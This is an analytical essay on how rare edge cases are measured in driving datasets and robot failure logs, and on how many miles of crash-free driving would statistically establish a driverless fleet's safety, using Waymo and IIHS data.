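The comparison with CODA is misleading because it extrapolates from images that people chose for their unusual objects. A class that appears in one of CODA's 1,500 images has a calculated rate of 67 per 100,000. But if that image is one of the Chinese ones, the search found the class once in about a million images, or 0.1 per 100,000. CODA's rarest classes could therefore be much rarer on the road than SearchAD's.

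Some teams turn such counts into a rarity score. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, do this for 500 hours of videos that people filmed while walking through 30 cities, which serve as training data for machines such as delivery robots. If $n$ of $N$ scenes contain a feature, such as a type of object at a certain distance, its score is

$$\log\frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

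The score measures rarity in the collection, which may differ from rarity in the street. For example, Xia and colleagues removed doorways, stairs and elevators before they started, although a delivery robot may well meet all three. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) applies a similar score to scene elements from several merged datasets, which distorts the frequencies if some of those datasets were already selections. If 100 of 100,000 ordinary scenes show a fallen tree, the score is 6.9. Adding a special collection of 1,000 fallen trees lowers it to 4.5, even though fallen trees have not become more common in the street.

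None of this establishes a power law. Li and colleagues invoke Zipf's law for the class counts in CODA, but report no fitted exponent and no comparison with a log-normal or any other distribution. The literature seems to lack a formal test on object counts from a general driving dataset. Such a test would be hard to do convincingly with a dozen classes, or even with CODA's 34, whose counts partly reflect what the detector had filtered out.

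*Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) gives a better example, from outside driving. Annotators labelled the objects in images without a predefined list of classes, and the paper plots the probability that the next object would need a new class, which is a novelty rate per object. The rate fell as the work went on and had reached about one in 300. The object frequencies resembled Zipf's law, while those in datasets such as COCO and ImageNet were more uniform because their makers had balanced the classes by hand. Someone who counted objects in a balanced dataset could easily and wrongly conclude that the distribution had a light tail.

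### How a taxonomy changes the count

Schmidt and colleagues summarise the levels into which researchers have also sorted corner cases. The pixel level covers image faults, such as overexposure, and the domain level covers changes in general conditions, such as fog. The object level covers unfamiliar things, and the scene level covers familiar things in an unusual place or number. The scenario level covers patterns that unfold over time, including risky ones already in the training data.

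Schmidt and colleagues replace these levels with a distinction between unfamiliar objects (semantic corner cases) and shifts in general conditions (covariate corner cases). Both kinds of scene have a probability close to zero under the training data. Once engineers add foggy recordings to the training data, fog is no longer a corner case, even if the car still drives badly in it. They also point out that one earlier scheme treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have sold systems that operate only in traffic jams.

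To see how much the choice matters, imagine a car trained on city streets with plenty of traffic jams and pedestrians, but no fog, overexposed images or dogs. It meets five situations in one morning:

| Situation | Level | New relative to the training data | Meets CODA's criteria | Meets nuReasoning's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun overexposes an image, and the car carries on | Pixel | Yes | No | No |
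| Fog makes the car slow down | Domain | Yes | No | Yes |
| A dog lies in the lane, and the car stops | Object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected gridlock makes the car wait | Scene | No | No | Yes |
| A person steps out from behind a van, and the car brakes | Scenario | No | No | Yes |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The same morning contains one, three, four or five corner cases, depending on how they are counted. The totals would change again if the car's detector had missed the person, because CODA counts familiar road users as corner cases when a detector fails to recognise them.

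### Rare is not the same as hard

Models do far worse on CODA than on ordinary images. RetinaNet, a detector trained on BDD100K, has an average recall of 40.4% on BDD100K, which roughly means that it finds that share of the labelled objects, averaged over stricter and looser standards for how well it must locate them. On CODA its average recall is 12.8%, the best result of any detector that Li and colleagues tested. This drop doesn't by itself show that the world contains a heavy tail of situations that cars can't handle.

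Over 90% of the objects in CODA belong to classes other than the usual road users, and many of the detectors had not been trained to report them. Most of the corner cases are traffic cones and barriers, which are common on the road but rare in the detectors' training labels.

CODA's selection method also lowers detectors' scores. Suppose a detector misses one object in ten, at random, on a road with nothing rare on it. A dataset of only the objects it missed would give that detector a recall of zero, and a similar detector would probably do badly too. Li and colleagues found a sign of this effect. RetinaNet's recall was 10.2% on the Chinese images, which they had selected with the help of a detector, and 12.8% on CODA as a whole. It must therefore have done better on the German and Singaporean images, which people had selected without a detector. The difference could also come from the cities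 or the cameras.

Xia and colleagues separate rarity from difficulty with a formula for a model's average error:

$$R(f) = \sum_z p(z)\, r_f(z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the share of scenes that belong to kind $z$, and $r_f(z)$ is the average error of model $f$ on that kind. A benchmark of rare scenes measures $r_f$ for kinds where $p$ is small. It can't measure whether the tail is heavy, because that depends only on $p$, and the benchmark's makers changed the proportions of each kind when they selected scenes.

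A model's performance on rare situations doesn't show how many kinds of rare situation there are. A city might have only two kinds of driving, 88% by day and 12% at night. A model trained on daytime recordings would probably do worse at night, but one large batch of night recordings might fix that. Another city could have a million rare kinds of situation, all of which a car handles well by slowing down. *Dash2Sim* calls the distribution of driving scenarios heavy-tailed because each further hour of fleet driving brings mostly common ones, but that would also be true if the tail were light.

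By the same formula, if rare scenes make up 0.032% of miles, as in Waymo's case study, a model's failure rate per mile has to be about 3,100 times as high there as elsewhere for these scenes to cause half of all failures. A ratio that high is possible, since ordinary miles are easy, but a benchmark without ordinary miles can't be used to confirm it.

Huang and colleagues trained versions of the same planning model on two datasets, their own and NAVSIM, which contains mainly ordinary driving. Higher scores are better, and the two columns use different scales:

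| Training data | Score on NAVSIM | Score on nuReasoning |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | 82.0 | 52.6 |
| nuReasoning | 72.7 | 73.1 |

The model trained on ordinary driving does badly on rare scenes, but the model trained on rare scenes also falls behind on ordinary driving. If a gap like this proved that scenes were rare in the world, ordinary driving would be rare too. A simpler explanation is that models do worse on data unlike their training data, whether the difference lies in the scenes or the cameras. (The second model also had extra training in explaining scenes and decisions. With planning data alone, it scored 65.0 on nuReasoning.)

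The simulated benchmark Fail2Drive allows a fairer comparison because it tests each model on both standard scenarios and rare ones, such as animals crossing or a fully blocked road. According to *BLUE* (2026), a camera-based model from 2022 succeeded in 39.1% of the standard scenarios and 31.4% of the rare ones. A planner given facts about the simulated world that a real car would have to infer from its sensors fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. The planner's name, PDMLite-F2D, suggests that somebody adapted it to this benchmark, so its result is not an independent test of coping with surprises. The result does show that most of these rare scenes are not hard to drive through once a system knows what is there.

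The other recent benchmarks can't show whether performance falls in edge cases, because they report no score for the same models on ordinary driving. On Waymo's dataset, one of the strongest models scored 7.99 out of 10 for how closely its planned path matched paths that human raters preferred. On the German scenes, the best model scored 5.06 out of 10, but a low score there is partly due to the scale. The human driver's own steering and acceleration, reduced to simple commands and run through a basic model of a car, scored only 5.93.

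### What a dataset would need

To measure how often rare situations occur, a team would have to start from a random sample of miles. Abrecht and colleagues warn that such a sample is very difficult to get for something as varied as driving, and that engineers often include extra severe events on purpose, which makes those events look more common than they are. The team can correct for oversampling if it records how much it oversampled. For example, reviewers could watch everything the search rules select plus one in 1,000 of the rejected miles, and count each scene from the rejected miles 1,000 times in the totals.

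The team would also need to decide, before looking at the scenes, when two of them count as the same kind. If it fixed the list of kinds in advance, it could not record any new ones. The ADE20K annotators could add to their list as they worked, and a driving team could do the same with a fixed rule, such as counting two scenes as the same kind if one repair would handle both.

Finally, the team would have to publish how many times each kind appeared, counting ten cars at one flooded junction as a single occasion. *Processing and Analyzing Real-World Driving Data* (2025) gives braking events and cut-ins per kilometre for Hyundai customers' trips, so such rates are practical for common events. Rare events require more driving. At one unusual scene per 430 miles, collecting 400 from a purely random sample would take about 172,000 miles, or nearly 7,000 hours of recordings at 25 miles per hour.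 If 40 of the 400 were the only examples of their kind, the Good-Turing estimate would be one new kind per 4,300 miles.

Waymo's case study covered 37 times that distance, and the company has reviewers and software that could do most of the sorting. Waymo would still need to check a sample of the rejected miles and group the scenes more finely than the 11 published categories do. Each of those categories presumably contains many scenes, so using them alone would give an estimated rate of zero for new kinds.

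## What failure records of other robots show

Warehouse robots repeat a narrow task thousands of times a day, and sensors or people check whether each attempt worked. Their records therefore include the ordinary cases that edge-case datasets leave out. If the heavy tail were mainly a problem of public roads, indoor robots should stop failing in new ways fairly quickly.

### Packages and shelves

Amazon's Robin is a robot arm with suction cups that lifts packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and puts them on small mobile robots. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) covers a period in which the fleet handled over 200 million packages, at up to five million a day. The robot can fail by finding no workable way to pick up a package, by dropping it, or by lifting more than one. Later in 2023, the fleet's total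 passed two billion packages, according to *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*, by the same team.

The fleet's success rate was 98%, so at five million packages a day it failed about 100,000 times a day. Nearly all of these failures must have been repeats of familiar ones. A sizeable share had causes that the software's model of the scene did not include, such as worn suction cups.

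Amazon also compared ways of choosing which package to pick first, with about 1.16 million picks for each. Picks chosen by hand-written rules failed 7.7% of the time, and those chosen by a model trained on earlier picks failed 6.3% of the time. Both rates are well above the fleet's 2%, perhaps because the tests counted failures differently or ran at harder sites. Li and colleagues argue that writing a rule for every possible scenario quickly becomes intractable. The model had no list of special cases and instead learnt from features such as the flatness of a package and the number of suction cups touching it, so the improvement came from judging all picks a little better. The theory that systems improve by finding and fixing one kind of failure at a time leaves out this sort of improvement.

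Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, tested software that also adjusts where the suction cups land. In a million picks with it and a million without, missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, but picks of several packages at once rose from 0.84% to 0.89%, probably because a better grip also lifts the neighbouring package. A missed package causes a delay of a few seconds if it stays on the belt, but needs a person if it falls off. The missed-pick rate counts both, so it doesn't show how often people had to step in. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), which covers about 17,000 attempts at picking single items, estimates that a better model could reduce such drops by 41%.

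Amazon's Stow robot has a harder job. It pushes items into crowded fabric shelves behind elastic bands, in a warehouse with more than a million different products. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, had people check the outcome of 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85,859 |
| Item not stowed, but kept in the gripper for another try | 9,311 |
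| Item fell to the floor | 3,767 |
| Item damaged | 244 |
| Other defect | 819 |

The "other" category makes up 17% of the defects, but it includes ordinary problems such as an item hanging out of its bin or a band that did not close. The damage cases are a better place to look for a long tail of rare causes. The four causes that Hudson and colleagues quantify, including items hitting the floor and books catching on their neighbours, account for roughly 55% of the damage. The remaining cases, about 110, could each have a different cause or share a few.

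### One log, two novelty rates

*ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a public collection of images and videos from another Amazon robot, which moves single items from containers to trays. It covers over 235,000 picks of over 190,000 different objects. Those two totals are enough for a seen-once estimate, even without a count for each object.

Let $n$ be the number of picks, $K$ the number of different objects, and $f_1$ the number of objects picked exactly once. The other $K - f_1$ objects each account for at least two picks, so

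$$n \ge f_1 + 2(K - f_1)$$

which rearranges to

$$f_1 \ge 2K - n = 380{,}000 - 235{,}000 = 145{,}000$$

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next pick is of a new object is $f_1/n$, which is between 62% and 81%. The upper limit is $K/n$, because $f_1$ can't exceed $K$. The power-law exponent $a$, estimated as $f_1/K$, is at least 0.76. By that law, cutting the rate of new objects to a tenth would take nearly 17,000 times as many picks. A warehouse with a fixed range of products would run out of new ones long before then, but new products keep arriving. The totals are rounded, and the estimate is too high if the team chose picks for variety.

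The same collection sorts defects into three kinds: the robot picked several objects, a package opened, or a package came apart. It has thousands of examples of each, so no kind appears only once and the estimated rate of new kinds is zero. The tail is extremely heavy if each product counts as its own kind, but absent if the kinds are these three defects. Neither way of counting is quite right for an engineer, since a shampoo bottle and a paperback may open for different reasons.

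Unfamiliar objects were not always the hardest, either. Mitash and colleagues trained a model to outline the objects in containers of mixed goods. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.72 on similar images, 0.25 on images from another warehouse, and 0.11 on containers packed with copies of a single product. Such containers are common in warehouses, but the training images showed mixed goods.

### Robots that ran for weeks

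Mobile robots of the early 2000s broke down so often that their failure logs reveal little about rare situations. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot used by the military or in search and rescue, including at the World Trade Center. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) put the average time between failures in the field at 6 to 20 hours. If such a robot also failed once per 1,000 hours because of something nobody had anticipated, those failures would make up at most 2% of its log.

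A European research project did much better a decade later. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes wheeled robots that patrolled an office in England and guided visitors around a care home in Vienna. Over four deployments, they operated for 104 days and covered 116 km. A run ended when the robot failed beyond recovery or needed unscheduled help from an expert. In 2014 there were 36 runs, averaging 28 hours, and most failures came from software that crashed or froze. After the team made the software more robust, the 2015 deployments needed only seven runs, which averaged nine days, with the longest lasting 28.

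Of those seven runs, two ended because of bugs in the project's own software and four because of faults in other software or hardware. The seventh ended when a decorator switched the robot off. Only that last one sounds like an edge case, and seven runs are too few to reliably estimate how often edge cases end a run.

The robots ran into trouble far more often than their runs ended. In 2015 they made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation failures, about 34 per kilometre, and 900 succeeded. When a robot's bumper touched something, a safety switch cut the motors, and the robot had to ask anyone nearby to push it free. This worked 177 times, or nearly three times a day. Help from non-experts did not end a run. Carpets are a foreseeable obstacle in an office, but only 16 of 263 attempts to get unstuck from one succeeded.

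The CoBots, four robots that ran errands at Carnegie Mellon University, travelled much farther in total. Carnegie Mellon University (2014) announced in November 2014 that they had passed 1,000 km. Hawes and colleagues give their totals as 1,279.5 hours in 3,199 runs, or about 24 minutes per run. That average is a poor measure of reliability, because the robots could not charge themselves and a run could end without a failure. The CoBots also depended on passers-by. *The 1,000-km challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) lists "symbiotic autonomy" among the project's methods, meaning that a robot asks people for help with things it can't do, such as pressing a lift button.

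### Surgical robots

A surgeon controls a surgical robot's movements, so the robot fails mostly because the machine breaks, rather than because software misjudges a scene. The failure records still help show how a large "other" category arises.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analyzes 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013 in a US Food and Drug Administration database. The reports cover 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, although the robot did not cause all of the deaths and injuries. The paper sorts the 9,382 reports that describe technical problems into five named categories, such as electrical arcing and broken pieces falling into the patient, and an "other" category. The "other" category holds 5,026 reports, 47% of the total, which suggests that rare kinds of problems together make up a large share of failures.

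But 3,201 of those 5,026 reports describe broken instruments or parts. If breakage had its own category, 1,825 reports would remain in this one, or 19% of the technical problems. Dividing failures too finely can also mislead. Nine of the robot's most frequent error codes have the same description: two sensors give different positions for a joint. Counting codes would give nine kinds of failure where an engineer might see one.

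Reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012, and press coverage had grown, so the rise may not mean the robots became less reliable. Injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 on.

Hospitals that count their own robot failures find more of them. A Korean hospital recorded 43 failures in 1,797 operations, or 2.4%, according to Alemzadeh and colleagues' summary of a 2009 study by Kim and others. The summary lists ten kinds of failure, which occurred 10, 9, 6, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. These add up to 40, so three failures are missing from the list.

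Two kinds of failure appeared only once, so the estimated novelty rate is 2 per 1,797 operations, or about one new kind per 900 operations. The standard error is $\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 4} = 3.2$ per 1,797 operations, which is larger than the estimate. If the three missing failures were each of a different, unlisted kind, five kinds would have appeared once and the estimate would be about one per 360 operations. Chao's formula gives a minimum of half an unseen kind for the published list. The tail of rare kinds is short, but it would be short for almost any set of failures sorted into categories as broad as "robotic arm" and "system error".

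### A robot under the sea

Sentry is an underwater research robot that works in an environment its operators can't control. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed reports from 445 of its dives, drawn from about 5,400 hours and 12,000 km of operation. They counted any departure from the plan as a failure, including changes forced by the weather.

By this measure, 192 dives had a failure, or one such dive per 28 hours. Only 24 of them ended in an aborted mission, or one per 225 hours. In the other 168, Sentry completed its mission after the robot or its operators dealt with the problem.

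Two language models sorted the failures by cause into hardware, software, environment and human error. No cause accounted for a majority, though mechanical and electrical faults were the most common. There was no "other" category, so every failure had to go into one of the four, however strange. Even though the questions about each dive were this broad, the two models fully agreed on only 68% of the cases that took several steps to classify, and the researchers settled the remaining 123 by hand.

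### General-purpose robots in factories

Most robots in factories repeat fixed movements. Companies are now trying out robots, some of them humanoid, that use general-purpose AI models to do more varied tasks.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of an attempt to use robots for packaging at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two robot arms had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box beside the product. The team controlled the lighting, fixed the box and bin in place, and trained an existing model on 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours of data. People doing this job shake the bag to settle its contents, but the team dropped that step because the model could not learn it reliably.

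The success rate fell short of expectations. In the two final trials without simplifications, each with a bin of 30 bags, the published percentages are consistent with 13 failures per trial, which would mean a success rate of about 57%. They are also consistent with 26 failures per trial, which would mean about 13%. In 65% of the failures, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. The robot picked up several bags in 23%, did not fully insert the bag in 15%, and grasped it badly in 15%, with some failures counted more than once. Each of these mistakes happened at least four times, so the robot was failing at its ordinary task before rare situations had much chance to matter.

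Companies have reported better results for humanoids in 2026. Siemens says that HMND 01, a wheeled humanoid, moved containers at its Erlangen factory for more than eight hours in a trial. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) also covered the trial. IIoT World describes AGIBOT's G2 loading tablet computers into test stations in China. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* lists a three-hour run in which two Xiaomi humanoids fitted nuts at the company's car plant.

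| Robot | Reported speed | Reported success rate | Implied failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMND 01 | 60 moves an hour | above 90% | fewer than 6 |
| AGIBOT G2 | 310 units an hour | above 99.9% | fewer than 0.3 |
| Xiaomi humanoids | one cycle per 76 seconds | 90.2% | about 5 |

The figures apparently come from the companies involved, and none of them measures the time between human interventions. Eight hours of uptime at a success rate just above 90% could include more than 40 failed moves. The robot may have corrected many of these itself, or people may have stood by to help. A log of who touched the robot and when would show how often people intervened.

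### Where the unusual cases go

These records differ too much in what they count for a ranking of the settings by reliability:

| Record | Exposure | What counts as a failure | Rate | Share in no specific category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Stow | 100,000 attempts | Item dropped, damaged or badly placed | 4.8% | 17% |
| STRANDS, 2015 | About 1,500 hours | End of a run | One per 214 hours | None of 7 |
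| Korean hospital | 1,797 operations | Robot or instrument failure | 2.4% | 3 of 43 missing from the list |
| Sentry | About 5,400 hours | Dive that departed from the plan | One per 28 hours | None, by design |

A controlled environment prevents some unusual situations. The fixed box in Erlangen can't be in the wrong place, and STRANDS marked areas of the map that its robots were never to enter. But many others still occur, and people deal with them.

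In Amazon's Stow system, one person for every three robots unpacks each item, checks it for damage, and rejects whatever the robot can't handle, such as liquids. Amazon designed the system for 80% of the warehouse's items, so out of 100 arriving items, about 20 would go to people before the robot touched them. At the measured rates, the robot would drop or damage about three of the other 80 on the first attempt. The robot's failure record would therefore leave out most of the cases that people have to handle.

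In other settings, people and robots divide the work differently. Surgeons switched to a non-robotic technique in 7% of the reported events, and in 62% of those involving system errors. According to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit still has to work in partly separated areas for safety, so people keep out of its way. A driverless taxi can call a remote assistant, but nobody checks the street before it drives there. Its operator can decide in advance not to run it in snow or on freeways, but can't rule out a particular obstacle, such as a fallen ladder.

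Failures are also less serious in a warehouse. Stow put away 224 items an hour in March 2025, so at the measured rates each robot would drop or damage something about every six minutes. A dropped item can usually stay on the floor until someone picks it up. Even so, Hudson and colleagues write that expanding the system will require a disproportionate effort to reduce these defects, because people have to fix each one.

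## How many miles would show that a fleet is safe

Fatal car crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without one, and people then disagree about how much that proves about its safety. The owner of a warehouse robot that drops something every six minutes, by contrast, can measure its failure rate precisely within days.

### What a record without deaths proves

The formula for missing a kind of situation also applies to deaths. At a rate of $\lambda$ deaths per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3. A fleet that has driven $n$ miles without a death can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that

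$$\lambda < \frac{3}{n}$$

The 95% means that a fleet whose true rate was $3/n$ deaths per mile or higher would get through $n$ miles without a death at most 5% of the time.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this rule to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

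That figure is a minimum, because it allows no deaths at all. After one death the 95% limit rises from $3/n$ to $4.74/n$, so the fleet would need 435 million miles to make the same claim. After two deaths it would need 578 million. Other claims take longer still:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
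| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the middle row, a 20% margin of error requires 96 deaths because a count of $x$ random events has a 95% margin of error of about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ as a share of the count. The last row shows the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if the fleet really is 20% better. If the fleet were only 5% better, the test would need 215 billion miles.

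Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made the same argument about aircraft software in 1993, saying that testing could not show that it fails less than once per billion hours. By the rule above, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

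Littlewood and Strigini made a related point the same year. If a program has run for time $t$ without failing, and the assessor started with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it runs for a further time $s$ without failing is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\, t e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

The chance of another clean run of the same length is therefore only 50%, and the chance of one ten times as long is 9%.

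### Starting with an opinion

Engineers usually have some grounds for confidence in a car before it reaches the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a cautious way to use that confidence. The assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the fleet already meets an ambitious goal, a death rate of $\epsilon$ per mile or lower. Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that leaves the least confidence after the test.

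If no deaths occur, the worst case puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the rest just above $p$, the rate the fleet has to beat. A bad fleet is hardest to detect when it is only slightly too dangerous. The confidence that the fleet beats $p$ after $n$ miles is then

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for the miles gives

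$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as $p$ and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. An assessor who is 90% confident in advance that the fleet meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. At 50% confidence, the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

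The first assessor needs fewer miles mainly because they start at 90% confidence and need only reach 95%. It is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a person before it has driven in traffic. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on simple backup systems that engineers can verify separately and that bring the car to a safe stop. But such a backup helps only if something detects the danger, and Waymo's cars have driven into closed freeway lanes, apparently without recognising the closure.

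If there is a single death, the same method requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million for the assessor who started at 90%. The worst case is now a belief that the fleet is either slightly too dangerous or so safe that a death would be extremely unlikely. The 1.6 billion figure depends on the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one per million billion miles. At one per thousand billion, the requirement would be about 920 million miles.

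Poor records can also mislead a cautious assessor. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log gives only the total, the assessor has to guess the split. They show that even guesses meant to be pessimistic can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

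### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car) by the end of June 2026. It publishes how far its crashes fall below a human benchmark, both as a percentage and as a number of crashes. The counts below are calculated from those two figures, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction, with 95% interval |
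|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

Differences this large are not due to chance. Of the three most serious crashes, two were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area. Early results from a new city are much weaker evidence. Waymo (2026) reported no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have 1.2, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result.

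Whether a fleet looks safe also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo calculates its benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because counting crashes would understate how often each driver crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, each has had one crash in 100 miles, but dividing crashes by total mileage gives one in 200.

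People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, by a federal estimate, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark to compensate. If it divides the benchmark by 0.68, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% without the adjustment, instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries aren't adjusted this way, so they are probably slightly too low, which puts Waymo at a disadvantage. None of the benchmarks adjusts for the time of day.

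Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because nobody inside can get hurt. That can't explain the whole difference, since airbags inflate with or without passengers, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries.

### Two deaths, and a comparison that falls just short

At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit several vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks such incidents for lawyers, describes this as the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian. According to a company account relayed by Boing Boing (2025), another vehicle struck the motorcyclist less than a second later and drove away. The Waymo was moving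 at 8 miles per hour, according to the crash report reproduced on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

Neither death appears to be the Waymo's fault, but leaving them out would make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmark includes crashes that the other driver caused. With two deaths in $n$ miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate is $6.30/n$, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

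That is above Kalra and Paddock's 1.09, but their figure counts deaths on all American roads, including freeways. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, gives a closer comparison. On non-freeway roads in four urban areas where Waymo operates, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have had six fatal crashes by June 2026. A fleet no better than human drivers would have had a 6% chance of two or fewer, so Waymo's two is an encouraging result but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

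Waymo says it has too few miles for a significant comparison of fatalities and does not publish one. A few more crashes could also change the figures for serious injuries. In November 2026, after the published data end, a crash in Phoenix involved two Waymo cars and left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). If the police report lists a serious injury and both cars made contact, Waymo's method will count the crash twice, raising the serious-injury count from three to five.

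### The insurance institute's check

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers without using Waymo's benchmark. They started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. After combining reports of the same incident, they had 977 incidents. They excluded 241 that were not crashes, took place off public roads, happened while a person was driving the autonomous car, or had unusable descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and answered yes or maybe for 159.

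Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

The result depends heavily on which crashes count. The researchers cautiously included every "maybe". Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate if only the 25 definite cases counted, and 83% higher if all 372 of its driverless incidents on public roads counted, including scrapes that no person would report. Comparing raw counts of robotaxi incidents with police statistics is a mistake because the raw counts include those scrapes.

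Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3.6% higher, given as 3% in the study and 4% in IIHS's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles there, where human drivers would have had 1.9, so its true rate could be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

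San Francisco is the more interesting disagreement, because Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. Its benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's human rate is 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that. The institute's area also includes Oakland and other places around the bay, where driving is easier than in the dense districts that Waymo serves. Waymo's weighting is more appropriate for its own service, but it helps that a less favourable benchmark also shows a reduction. (For injury crashes alone, the institute's figures give 76% in San Francisco, based on five crashes.)

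The institute still had to take the mileage from Waymo. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates.

### How a car can be safe and often surprised

Waymo's cars can meet strange situations often and still have a low crash rate. In California, they made about 4,900 stops per million miles in which the car was thought to need help, while the whole fleet had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is more than 7,000 stops for every injury crash. Most of the failures behind Waymo's recalls also ended in a traffic violation, a blocked lane or minor damage.

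The search of Waymo's logs for rare scenes found about one unusual scene per 430 miles, or 2,300 per million miles. Even if every injury crash arose from such a scene, only about one scene in 3,500 would end in an injury.

Meanwhile, the cars avoid a great many ordinary crashes. They don't drink, look at a phone or fall asleep. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. The savings are greatest where attention and obedience to signals matter most:

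| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing paths at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

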